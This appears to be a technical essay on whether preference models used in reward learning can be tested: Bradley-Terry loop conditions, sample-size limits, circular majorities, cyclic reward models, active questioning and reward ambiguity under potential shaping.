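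A few choices can't reveal L, the limit on how much a small change in the options can change what a user picks, because they don't show how abruptly the user's choices would change between the observed menus. Anyone inferring the user's values therefore has to assume this limit. For replies to a medical question, the assumption is hard to justify. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text, but it can turn good advice into dangerous advice and reverse the user's choice. A developer could measure similarity by meaning instead, but would then need to know which differences in meaning matter to this user, which is part of what the choices were supposed to reveal.

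## Testing the probabilistic models behind reward learning

Tests of orderings and budgets check for answers that a model rules out, but the Bradley-Terry model gives every answer some chance. Under this model, someone with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for replies A, B and C picks A over B, B over C and C over A about 6 percent of the time. One such cycle therefore can't contradict the model, so a test has to measure how often people give each answer.

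The model is still the standard starting point for reward learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that a reply's appeal on any occasion is its reward plus random noise with a particular distribution. A user who chooses between replies by tossing a coin fits the model exactly, with equal rewards for all the replies, so a test's power to detect random choice is the wrong measure here.

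### What Bradley-Terry choice rules out

If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these odds of picking A over B:

P(A over B) / P(B over A) = e^(r(A) − r(B)).

If we multiply the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A, the exponents add up to zero, so the product is 1. The model therefore requires that

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C).

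Both triples below have the same first two frequencies, but only one satisfies this condition.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 4/45 | 4/45 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/27 | 2/27 |

The same argument applies to longer loops, and each independent loop in the comparison graph adds one restriction. If the frequencies meet every restriction, there are rewards that fit them. To find these rewards, we can set one reply's reward to zero and add the log odds along the lines from it to each other reply. Every route to a reply gives the same total.

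The second triple fails even though a majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. These frequencies could come from a group in which two thirds of people rank the replies A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. That group violates the model even though everyone in it has a stable ordering, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would satisfy it. The test checks whether a single scale of rewards with the same noise for every reply describes the answers, not whether people have preferences.

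The test also reveals little about the exact shape of the noise. If the noise were normally distributed, the first two frequencies would imply that people pick A over C 80.5 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. Telling these two rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers.

Detecting the failure in the second triple is easier, but still takes far more answers than one user is likely to give. With the usual approximation for the log odds, a test at the 5 percent level needs about 220 answers to each of the three questions to have 80 percent power.

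### One pair per prompt

Most language-model comparison data can't support even this test. If each prompt has its own two replies, the comparison graph has no loops, so neither transitivity nor the Bradley-Terry model restricts the answers.

Asking more people about the same pairs doesn't help test the model. If 70 percent of a thousand labellers prefer the first reply, a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, fits that result. If no comparisons with other replies also link the two, the data can't produce a conflicting estimate of the gap.

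The public Skywork collection shows how the problem arises in practice. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on its roughly 80,000 pairs. If no reply appears in more than one pair, these form about 80,000 separate lines and no loops.

UltraFeedback is more promising. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has four replies to each prompt, which make six pairs and three independent loops. But its annotations are ratings of each reply on several dimensions, not comparisons between replies. Comparisons derived from one set of ratings can't form a cycle around those loops, because the numbers are already in order. The same is true when an annotator ranks four replies and the developer splits the ranking into six pairs. UltraFeedback's ratings also come from an AI model, so a test on them would examine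 that model's judgements rather than people's.

A reward model fitted to separate pairs can still fail, because developers don't fit each reply's reward independently. They fit one neural network to all the prompts, which assumes that whatever makes a reply better for some prompts also makes similar replies better for others. For instance, a network that learns from medical questions to favour cited sources may wrongly favour them when asked for a poem. Choices held out from training can reveal this mistake.

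However, accuracy on held-out pairs isn't evidence for transitivity or for the Bradley-Terry formula. A different network could take both replies as input and predict the winner without assigning either a reward. It might predict separate pairs just as well, even if its predictions would form cycles among three replies to the same prompt. To test whether a single reward per reply is enough, a developer would have to add a third reply to some prompts and collect repeated comparisons of all three pairs.

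### The cost of a general test

Comparisons that form loops make a test possible, but the test may need a very large number of answers. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove lower bounds on how many are needed. They study an extension of Bradley-Terry to larger menus, in which each option's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to its reward. This model is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the ratio between the chances of picking A and B to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The condition is testable only if the graph linking each menu to its options contains a loop.

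Their limits apply to the best possible test against the hardest departure to detect among those at least δ from everything the model allows. Distance is measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. If d is the total size of all the menus, the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to √d/δ², apart from a factor that depends on the lengths of the loops.

| Menus used | Sum of menu sizes | Answers must grow at least in proportion to |
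|---|---|---|
| Every possible menu of n options | n × 2^(n−1) | √(n × 2ⁿ) / ((log n)^(5/2) × δ²) |
| Every pair among n options | n(n − 1) | n / δ² |

Going from 20 options to 40 doubles the limit for pairs but multiplies the limit for all menus by about 860. A developer who cares only about choices between two replies can therefore avoid most of this increase. However, testing only pairs does not show how people choose from larger menus.

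The proof constructs departures from the model that are hard to detect. If people split evenly on every pair, we can take three options and shift the frequencies so that 60 percent pick A over B, 60 percent pick B over C and 60 percent pick C over A. Each option gains as much in one comparison as it loses in the other, so its total number of wins doesn't reveal the change. We can do this to many groups of three at once, choosing the direction of the cycle for each, and the test must be able to detect every combination.

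We need at least two answers from the same triangle to start to see a pattern, because we don't know which way the shift goes. With n options, we can form about n²/6 triangles that share no pair, so if we choose questions at random, repeated answers from the same triangle become common only when the number of answers is roughly proportional to n. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is likely to include two with the same birthday, although there are 365 days in a year.

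If the comparisons form a single ring, the limit doesn't grow with the number of options, because one loop gives only one restriction to check. Seshadri and Ugander suggest this arrangement for experimenters who can collect only a few answers. However, it covers few of the possible violations, because it leaves out every pair of options that aren't adjacent in the ring.

These results limit what any test can achieve, but they don't provide a test that reaches those limits. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations by Cheng and Long in which the older, standard tests often rejected data that satisfied the condition, even in extremely large samples, and often passed data that violated it.

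### A test for repeated comparisons

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, provide a test for pairs and prove how small a departure it can detect. Suppose people compare every pair among n options k times in each order of presentation, with k at least 2. The size of a departure is roughly the typical gap between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. (More precisely, it is the root-mean-square gap, up to constant factors.) The smallest departure the test can reliably detect is proportional to

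1/√(nk),

and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Quadrupling either the number of options or the number of answers per pair therefore halves the smallest detectable departure. Extra options help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of rewards. With 100 options, 99 reward differences have to account for 4,950 pairs. The result also agrees with Seshadri and Ugander's limit, since setting the total number of answers, about n²k, equal to n/δ² gives δ = 1/√(nk).

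The test first fits rewards to all the answers. It then estimates the squared gap between the fitted and true probabilities for each pair, correcting for chance variation, and adds up these estimates across pairs. A large total is evidence against the model.

The test needs at least two answers per pair to correct for chance. If the model correctly predicts that 70 percent of people will pick A, any one person's answer still counts as either 0 or 100 percent. One answer isn't enough to tell whether the gap comes from chance or from a bad prediction, so the test leaves out pairs with only one. In a data set with one answer per pair, the total would be zero whatever the answers were.

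Makur and Singh use the loop restriction to decide how large the total must be to reject the model. They look for a cycle in the data, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and replace it with the same cycle in the opposite direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions are equally likely. They repeat these swaps and shuffle answers between the two orders of presentation to produce many artificial data sets, which show how the total would vary if the model were true. They reject the model if the real total is higher than 95 percent of the artificial ones. In simulations, this threshold was close to the one they got by generating data directly from Bradley-Terry models.

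Another simulation used 32 to 128 options, with 12 answers per pair. Each option had even odds against all but one opponent, where its chance of being chosen differed from 50% by between 16 and 32 percentage points. Whether the test worked depended on the size of that difference and hardly at all on the number of options. This matches the theory, in which adding options reduces the average difference, because a larger share of pairs fit the model, but makes the test more sensitive at the same rate.

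Makur and Singh show that the test also works with a random subset of the pairs, provided the number of pairs chosen grows at least in proportion to n log n. Estimating the rewards takes about as much data, so a developer who has enough data to fit rewards to a fixed set of replies can usually test the model too, if the comparisons overlap and people answer each one at least twice.

Small departures from the model can still affect the ranking. Makur and Singh construct a case in which their fitting method ranks one option above another, although the second wins a larger share of its comparisons. The average departure is proportional to 1/√n, which is about as small as the test can detect when k is fixed. Reward models are usually fitted by making the recorded answers as probable as possible. This method avoids the reversal if people judge every pair equally often, but it may not if some pairs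 get many more answers than others.

### Consistent people, circular majorities

When a Bradley-Terry model fails on answers from many people, the cause may be the pooling and not anyone's inconsistency. Suppose three labellers rank the same three replies:

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | C |
| Eli | B | C | A |
| Fay | C | A | B |

Dana and Fay prefer A to B, Dana and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, even though each labeller ranks the three replies consistently. The loop condition fails because its left side is 8/27 and its right side is 1/27. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

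A Condorcet cycle occurs when, for example, most labellers prefer reply A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, some reward function agrees with every majority exactly when there is no such cycle. They also find that if three or more labellers each draw a strict ranking at random, and every ranking has some chance of being drawn, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows.

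With few replies, cycles are much rarer. If three labellers rank three replies and all rankings are equally likely, the majorities form a cycle only one time in eighteen. The theorem also requires labellers' rankings to be this varied. If labellers instead have single-peaked preferences over reply length, an odd number of them can't produce a majority cycle, however many replies they compare. How often cycles occur in real comparison data therefore depends on what people disagree about, and can't be worked out from the theorem alone.

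To find out whether a cycle comes from pooling, a developer needs to know who gave each answer, and at least some people have to answer every question in the cycle. If Dana, Eli and Fay each answer all three questions, their answers show that each has an ordering. If three strangers had each answered a different question, the same cycle would not show whether anyone was inconsistent. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would remove the cycle caused by pooling, but each model would have far fewer answers to learn from.

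### Preference models that allow cycles

Some researchers have responded with models that can represent cycles. Zhang and colleagues give each reply a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow from the centre of a clock face. The logarithm of the odds that one reply beats another is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Each reply therefore tends to beat those up to half a turn ahead of it.

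If the arrows for A, B and C point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. When the arrows are about 0.9 units long, each option wins its comparison with the next about two thirds of the time, which matches the majorities among Dana, Eli and Fay. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the tips of all the arrows lie on a straight line that misses the centre. All the arrows then fall within half a turn, so no cycle is possible.

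This flexibility makes the model harder to contradict. If the arrows can have any length, the two-number version fits any win frequencies among three replies, as long as none is 0 or 100 percent. But Huang and colleagues prove that it can't represent four replies when three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. The arrows of the three replies surround the centre, so they can't all lie within the half turn ahead of the fourth.

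Longer lists remove this restriction too. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per reply, the model can fit any table of win frequencies, provided the chances of A beating B and of B beating A add up to 100 percent. This means the order in which people see the replies must not matter. A perfect fit by this version is therefore no evidence about the structure of anyone's preferences.

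Zhang and colleagues compared their model with Bradley-Terry on four sets of cyclic preferences that they constructed from UltraFeedback. Their model predicted 100 percent of the answers correctly on every set, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50 and 63 percent. No reward function can predict more than two of the three answers in a cycle correctly, so Bradley-Terry could have scored at most 67 percent, and it scored about 62 percent on three of the four sets. It is therefore a little unfair of Zhang and colleagues to describe its performance as similar to random guessing. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cycles when they are present, but not that people's preferences contain them.

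Ordinary benchmarks are a better test of whether the extra flexibility is useful. Huang and colleagues tested a third model, which adds a cyclic part to an ordinary reward difference. The table gives each model's highest percentage of correct answers across the sizes they tried.

| Benchmark and underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | Zhang and colleagues' model | Huang and colleagues' model |
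|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | not in this comparison |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | not in this comparison |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

Apart from the first row, the gains are under two percentage points. The researchers also tried several sizes of the newer models but only one of Bradley-Terry, so choosing the best size after seeing the scores favours the newer models. When Huang and colleagues removed individual design features from their model on Llama-3.1-8B, the score changed by between −0.97 and +0.58 points, so an advantage of 0.85 points over Bradley-Terry is no larger than the biggest of these changes.

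Better scores could come simply from having more parameters with which to predict the winner of each pair, rather than from finding cycles in what people want. The researchers trained all the models for these benchmarks on versions of the Skywork collection. If the pairs in that collection share no replies, it contains no loops from which a model could learn that preferences are circular.

A model with cycles also has no highest-scoring reply for the developer to aim for. Liu and colleagues analyse one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce a mixture of replies that wins at least half the time, on average, against any competitor. For Dana, Eli and Fay, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. This may be a fair compromise, but each person would get their clear favourite only a third of the time.

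## Why efficient questioning leaves little to test

An assistant can test a preference model only by asking questions whose answers might contradict it. If the model is right, the assistant can already predict those answers, so asking uses up the user's patience and teaches the assistant nothing. An assistant that learns as fast as possible therefore skips these questions.

### A short proof

Suppose users answer without error and the model is a finite list of strict orderings. Call an ordering *live* if it fits every answer so far, and suppose the assistant gives every live ordering a nonzero probability. The assistant is deciding whether to ask the user to compare A with B.

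1. If some live orderings rank A higher and others rank B higher, at least one ordering survives whichever reply the user picks. Neither answer can refute the model.
2. If all the live orderings rank A higher, a user who picks B refutes the model. But a user who picks A leaves every live ordering in place, so the assistant learns nothing.
3. Let p be the total probability of the live orderings that rank A higher. The information the assistant expects from the answer, measured in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, with a maximum of one bit when p is 1/2.
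4. An assistant that always asks the most informative question will therefore never ask one that could refute the model while another question could still teach it something.

At least one ordering remains consistent with the user's answers after every question, so the assistant always finishes with a perfect fit, even if the user tosses a coin for every answer. The theorist imagined by Basu and Echenique had to look for questions her theory couldn't fail, but an efficient learner asks such questions without looking for them.

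### Ranking eight replies

There are 40,320 ways to rank eight replies. Fifteen comparisons have only 32,768 patterns of answers, so they can't always identify the ranking. Sixteen can, if the assistant chooses them as follows:

1. Split the replies into four pairs and ask which is better in each (four comparisons).
2. Rank the four winners (at most five comparisons). Call them W1 to W4, from best to worst, and the replies they beat L1 to L4. L4 lost to the lowest winner, so it goes below all of them.
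3. Find L2's place among W3, W4 and L4, starting with the middle one (two comparisons).
4. Find L3's place among the replies already ranked below W3, of which there are at most three (at most two comparisons).
5. Find L1's place among the other six replies below W1 (at most three comparisons).

Each question compares two replies whose order is not yet settled, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. If the assistant uses all 16 comparisons, transitivity settles the other 12 of the 28 pairs (the "implied pairs").

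The comparison graph has 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 independent loops. If the analyst had fixed the same sixteen questions in advance, some answers could have formed a cycle. But the assistant chose each question after seeing the earlier answers, and it closed a loop only when those answers left both directions possible, so neither answer could form a cycle. Counting loops can therefore make a test look much harder than it was to an analyst who doesn't know how the questions were chosen.

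To test the ranking, the assistant has to ask about implied pairs. The table shows how well this works against a user who answers at random (the benchmark behind Bronars's index) and against one whose answers each have an independent 10 percent chance of contradicting the prediction.

| Implied questions asked | Chance of catching a random answerer | Chance of seeing any deviation at 10% |
|---|---|---|
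| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 72% |
| 22 | over 99.99% | 90% |

Five extra questions give a 31/32 chance of catching a random answerer, but they make the session almost a third longer. For the second user, a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one deviation requires 22 questions, more than it took to learn the ranking. Only 12 pairs are implied, so some of those questions would have to be repeats.

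Implied pairs are also easier to answer, because the two replies are never next to each other in the ranking. The extra questions will therefore usually miss slips on close calls. The original sixteen answers can't reveal any slips, because the assistant always finishes with a ranking that fits them perfectly. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of being a slip, 81 percent of sessions would contain at least one.

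Some systems add the implied answers to their data without asking for them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, describe a method that places each new recording of an agent's behaviour in a ranked list, then derives its comparisons with everything else on the list. For eight recordings, sixteen human answers could become 28 training labels. Because these labels come from a single ranking, they can't form a cycle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to noise. Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons*, go further in an older system for ranking things by crowd vote. When a result contradicts earlier ones, they change it to the closest result that doesn't.

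### How noise softens the conflict

Asking a question again can be informative if people make mistakes. Suppose each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the assistant starts with no idea whether a user prefers A or B. One pick of A makes it 90 percent likely that the user prefers A. A second pick of A raises this to about 99 percent, while a pick of B instead brings it back to 50 percent.

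The assistant can expect 0.21 bits of information from the repeat and 0.53 bits from a new question that it considers evenly balanced. Without noise, the repeat would provide zero bits and the new question one. Because noise makes repeats somewhat informative, an efficient learner will eventually return to old questions, and the answers will also show how consistent the user is. In a short session, though, it may never run out of new questions that are more informative.

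Noise also makes a contradiction harder to recognise, because no single answer is impossible. With a 10 percent error rate, two answers to the same question should differ 18 percent of the time. If they differ 40 percent of the time, the model or the assumed error rate is wrong. But an analyst who can raise the error rate after seeing the answers can explain any rate of disagreement up to 50 percent.

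The conflict is also weaker if the learner allows for people who don't fit its model. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a user who follows a ranking without error and one who answers by tossing a coin. Asking about an implied pair then gives 0.31 bits, because the answer helps to show which kind of user this is. A new question that divides the possible rankings evenly gives 0.5 bits, so the learner would still ask those first. But once it had a complete ranking, it would have a reason to continue by asking about implied pairs.

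The power guarantee proved by Gauthier and colleagues relies on the same idea, since their analyst allows for choice functions that no utility maximiser would have. They also describe faster methods, in which the analyst chooses each budget after seeing the earlier purchases. If utility is linear, the number of purchases needed then depends on the number of goods and the precision of their values, no longer on the permitted prediction error. But every shopper with linear utility satisfies GARP, so an analyst who assumes linear utility has already ruled out the violations that a GARP test looks for.

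### Active preference learning in practice

Active preference learning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this in CAPE, a method designed for users an assistant knows nothing about. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For each task, it considers 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and asks a new user about five of them. The user rates each of the five from 1 (strongly avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer), or expresses no preference.

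After each answer, CAPE updates its predictions for all the criteria and chooses the next question to reduce the uncertainty in those predictions. In one example, the first question is about a conversational tone. A user who answers 5 gets a question about humour next, while one who answers 1 gets a question about formal definitions. CAPE then predicts the user's views on the ten criteria the questions didn't cover.

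None of CAPE's five questions serves as a check on what it has already inferred about a user. It can't ask about the same criterion twice, because its selection rule removes each one after it has been used. Its predictions are probabilities, so an unexpected answer changes them but doesn't count as evidence against the model. If a user strongly rejected both a conversational tone and formal definitions, CAPE would update its estimate of that user's preferences and continue. The evaluation used simulated users, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test what happens when real people are inconsistent or change their minds.

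An assistant that learns while doing its job has another reason to avoid checking its predictions. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies a tutor that answers each question in two of six teaching styles and asks the student to choose. The paper scores the tutor by how far both answers fall short of the best one available. To check a confident prediction, the tutor would have to show an answer it expected the student to reject, which would lower its score. The students, again simulated, have preferences that stay fixed throughout a session, so the study can't show what the tutor would miss by never checking.

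Efficient questioning also loses its advantage when its assumptions fail. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through, or who decided in ways the model couldn't represent. Active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when preferences changed drastically and there were many features to weigh. When the model was badly wrong, it did about as well as random questions. So an assistant that gives up some efficiency to test its assumptions loses the least efficiency when those assumptions are false.

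### Designs that restore the test

The most direct remedy is to deliberately ask about pairs whose order earlier answers already imply, such as A and C after a user has preferred A to B and B to C. Each such pair uses up a question. With chatbot replies, the developer also has to generate at least three for the same prompt and show some of them more than once. A user who remembers the earlier answers can work out the consistent choice without thinking again about A and C. Putting other questions in between makes this less likely, but lengthens the session.

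Larger menus can avoid the extra question, because the proof above applies only to questions with two possible answers. Suppose a user has picked A over B, and the assistant wants to know how C compares with A. If it offers all three, a pick of A or C is as informative as a direct comparison, and a pick of B contradicts the earlier choice. Someone choosing at random would pick B a third of the time. But the user has to read another reply, and its presence may affect the choice, just as seeing frog's legs on the menu led the diner to order steak.

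Crossing budgets work in a similar way. Choices on part of the new budget line would contradict the earlier purchase, and choices on the rest would reveal more about the shopper's tastes. Moving the line can make the test more powerful but less informative, or the reverse. The test is most powerful when the new budget only just covers the earlier purchase, but then the only consistent choice is to buy the same again, and the analyst learns nothing new. Budgets also require things that people can divide, and more arithmetic than picking a reply.

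*Repeats after a delay* show whether an answer lasts. If the delay is short, people may remember what they chose and choose it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six comparisons in every session, shuffling the layout each time so that participants would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Efficient learners may therefore get less reliable answers than this average suggests, because they look for questions whose answers they can't predict, and some of those will be difficult choices for the user.

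Delays also cause participants to drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the study's attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. A changed answer also doesn't show that the earlier one was a mistake, because the person may have changed their mind.

Answers about chatbot replies may be less stable still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called that reply much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed favourite in every comparison and changed answers only by mistake, about one answer in five would be wrong. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which gave them cleaner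 data but removed many of the answers that people were most likely to change.

Questions drawn at random sometimes test the model by chance, and the analyst can't steer them away from comparisons the model might fail to predict. They also support guarantees about predictions for other questions of the same kind. The number of extra questions they require varies widely. To rank eight replies, the assistant must ask about all seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Random questions without repeats take about 25 of the 28 possible comparisons on average to include all seven, while chosen questions take at most sixteen. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that it took answers to more than 40 random questions to match 15 chosen ones. For CAPE, six random questions did as well as five chosen ones, so random drawing would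 add very few questions.

Finally, the developer can record predictions before the user answers. Systems like CAPE already calculate them, so this takes no extra questions, and it prevents anyone from adjusting the explanation afterwards. But the most informative questions are those with a predicted probability of 50 percent, and no single answer can prove such a prediction wrong. Across many users, a developer can still check how well the predicted percentages match the answers. Testing the model of one user requires confident predictions, which again means asking questions that are expected to reveal little.

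A developer can ask fewer extra questions overall by putting them to only one user in twenty. The answers can show whether the model suits people in general, but each of the other nineteen users will have fitted preferences that their own answers had little or no chance to contradict.

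## What a passed test leaves undetermined

Suppose a developer tests a user's preferences by asking them to compare every pair among six replies, and one ranking fits all fifteen answers. That would happen only 2 percent of the time if the user chose each answer by tossing a coin. The developer now has good evidence that this user ranks the replies, and knows the ranking. But the answers don't show how much the user prefers one reply to another, or why, or what they would choose in other circumstances.

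The strength of preferences matters when an assistant has to take risks. Suppose the assistant can either send reply B or try a rewrite that is equally likely to turn out as good as A or as bad as C. If the rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the rewrite is worth 2 on average, the same as B. If they are 100, 2 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the rewrite is worth about 25 times as much as B on average.

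### Many utilities fit the same purchases

With purchases, an analyst may not even learn the ranking. The consistent shopper had 4 to spend on each trip, and bought (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost 8 on the other trip, so the shopper never had to choose between them. With both λs set to 1, the Afriat inequalities require only that the utilities of the two bundles differ by no more than 4, so the shopper may prefer either bundle or be indifferent.

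*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats Afriat's theorem as a method of inverse reinforcement learning. It notes that multiplying a solution of the theorem's inequalities by any positive constant gives another solution. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) uses the theorem to test whether a radar is maximising a utility function. It calls the method "set-valued" because the method returns a set of utility functions rather than a single one.

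More data can shrink this set. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives conditions under which answers to two-option questions eventually single out one preference:

- The options form a mathematically well-behaved space, such as bundles of divisible goods or lotteries over fixed prizes.
- Every preference in the model is *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict.
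- The model is *closed*, so if a series of its preferences gets closer and closer to some preference, the model contains that one too.
- The questions are *exhaustive*. The options they use come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the analyst eventually asks about every pair of options used.

Suppose these conditions hold and some preference in the model fits the answers at every stage. Whichever fitting preference the analyst picks each time, the picks will converge on the same one. If the person has a preference that belongs to the model, the picks will converge on that preference.

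Local strictness rules out anyone who is indifferent across a whole region of options, including someone who is indifferent between everything. Any two different locally strict preferences then imply different answers to at least one question in an exhaustive series, so a false hypothesis eventually fails.

The model has to be closed as well. Suppose someone always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the analyst asks about numbers throughout that range except 0. After any finite set of questions, the analyst can fit a utility function that equals 1 at 0, drops to zero at some number smaller than any asked about so far, and then climbs back to 1. This function fits every answer but ranks 0 joint best, although the person likes it least. As the questions include smaller numbers, the analyst can move the drop closer to 0, so more questions need not correct the mistake. The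 fitted preferences approach one that is indifferent between 0 and everything else, which isn't locally strict. A closed model of locally strict preferences therefore can't contain them all.

For bundles of goods, it is enough to assume that people strictly prefer more of every good and satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

The paper's estimator for noisy choices doesn't require the analyst to know how often people make mistakes, provided they are always more likely to pick the option they prefer. But guaranteeing its accuracy can require an enormous number of questions. For lotteries over three prizes, halving the permitted error in the estimated utilities multiplies that number by 65,536, even if mistakes are no more common on close calls. The guarantee gives an upper limit on the number of questions needed, so fewer may be enough.

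None of this applies to a fixed list of replies, because no reply on the list has others arbitrarily close to it. Comparing every pair determines how the listed replies rank, but without further assumptions it reveals nothing about other replies.

### Many rewards produce the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst can change the reward function in a systematic way without changing what the person should do. This is called *potential shaping*. If R is the original reward, the new one is

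R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number. When we add up the discounted rewards over a series of steps, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation. This changes every plan's total by the same amount, so the same plan is still best.

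Suppose someone ends each day either at home or at a café. The red bus always takes them to the café and the blue bus home. They take the red bus every day, and their discount factor is 0.9. A simple explanation is that they get a reward of 1 for each day that ends at the café. Setting Φ to 100 for the café and 0 for home gives another.

| Journey | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
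| Home to café | 1 | 91 |
| Café to café | 1 | −9 |
| Café to home | 0 | −100 |
| Home to home | 0 | 0 |

Taking the red bus every day, starting from home, earns a total of 10 under either reward. The original gives 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the shaped one gives 91 − 9 × 9 = 10. Staying at home earns 0 under both. The original reward describes someone who likes the café, while the shaped one describes someone who loves arriving, slightly dislikes being there, and dreads leaving. We can't determine which description is right from the person's bus journeys.

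A third explanation is that they like the red bus and don't care where it goes, so they get a reward of 1 for each ride. This also fits every journey until the bus company swaps the two routes. Someone who wants to be at the café will then switch to the blue bus, while someone who likes the red bus will ride it home. An assistant that learned the wrong reward would then book the wrong bus, even though all its earlier predictions were correct.

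The shaped reward still works after the swap, because the cancellation works wherever the buses go, but the cancellation depends on the discount factor. If an assistant uses the shaped reward and plans with a factor of 0.95, taking the red bus every day is worth 91 − 9 × 19 = −80, so the assistant will keep the person at home. With the original reward, it would still send them to the café.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity of this kind there is under the three usual assumptions about behaviour: that people act optimally, that they are Boltzmann-rational, or that they balance reward against keeping their actions varied. They prove that under all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the developer uses the reward in the environment where the system learned it, but this guarantee does not extend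 to new environments.

Skalse and Abate also prove exactly which errors in the assumed behaviour each of these methods can tolerate. But even a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong account of where actions lead, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. Suppose the café visitor has the shaped reward and a discount factor of 0.9. An analyst who assumes 0.95 will see the daily trips and rule out the true reward, because a visitor with that reward and a discount factor of 0.95 would stay at home. Real people may not have a single discount factor. A large body of behavioural research suggests that they discount *hyperbolically*, so a day's delay matters more in the near future than in the distant future.

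Cao and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate build on, showed that combining observations from several environments can narrow down the reward. One week of journeys after the route swap would show whether the visitor likes the café or the red bus. Those journeys would not separate the original reward from the shaped one, but that matters only if the assistant plans with the wrong discount factor.

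### Consistent choices can serve any goal

*Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes using consistency tests to evaluate and train language models. A developer generates choice problems, asks the model to answer them in a fixed role, and measures how far the answers are from fitting some objective. The problems can ask for probabilities, spending decisions, or investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. Nobody has to label answers right or wrong, so developers can easily run many tests.

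Probabilities give the clearest example of what such a test can miss. Suppose a model says there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance that it stays dry. Someone who trusts these figures would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.20 to receive £1. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities allows a sure loss of this kind exactly when no probability distribution fits it. But a model that forecasts a 95 percent chance of rain and a 5 percent chance of dry weather every day in a desert passes the test, even though its forecasts are badly wrong.

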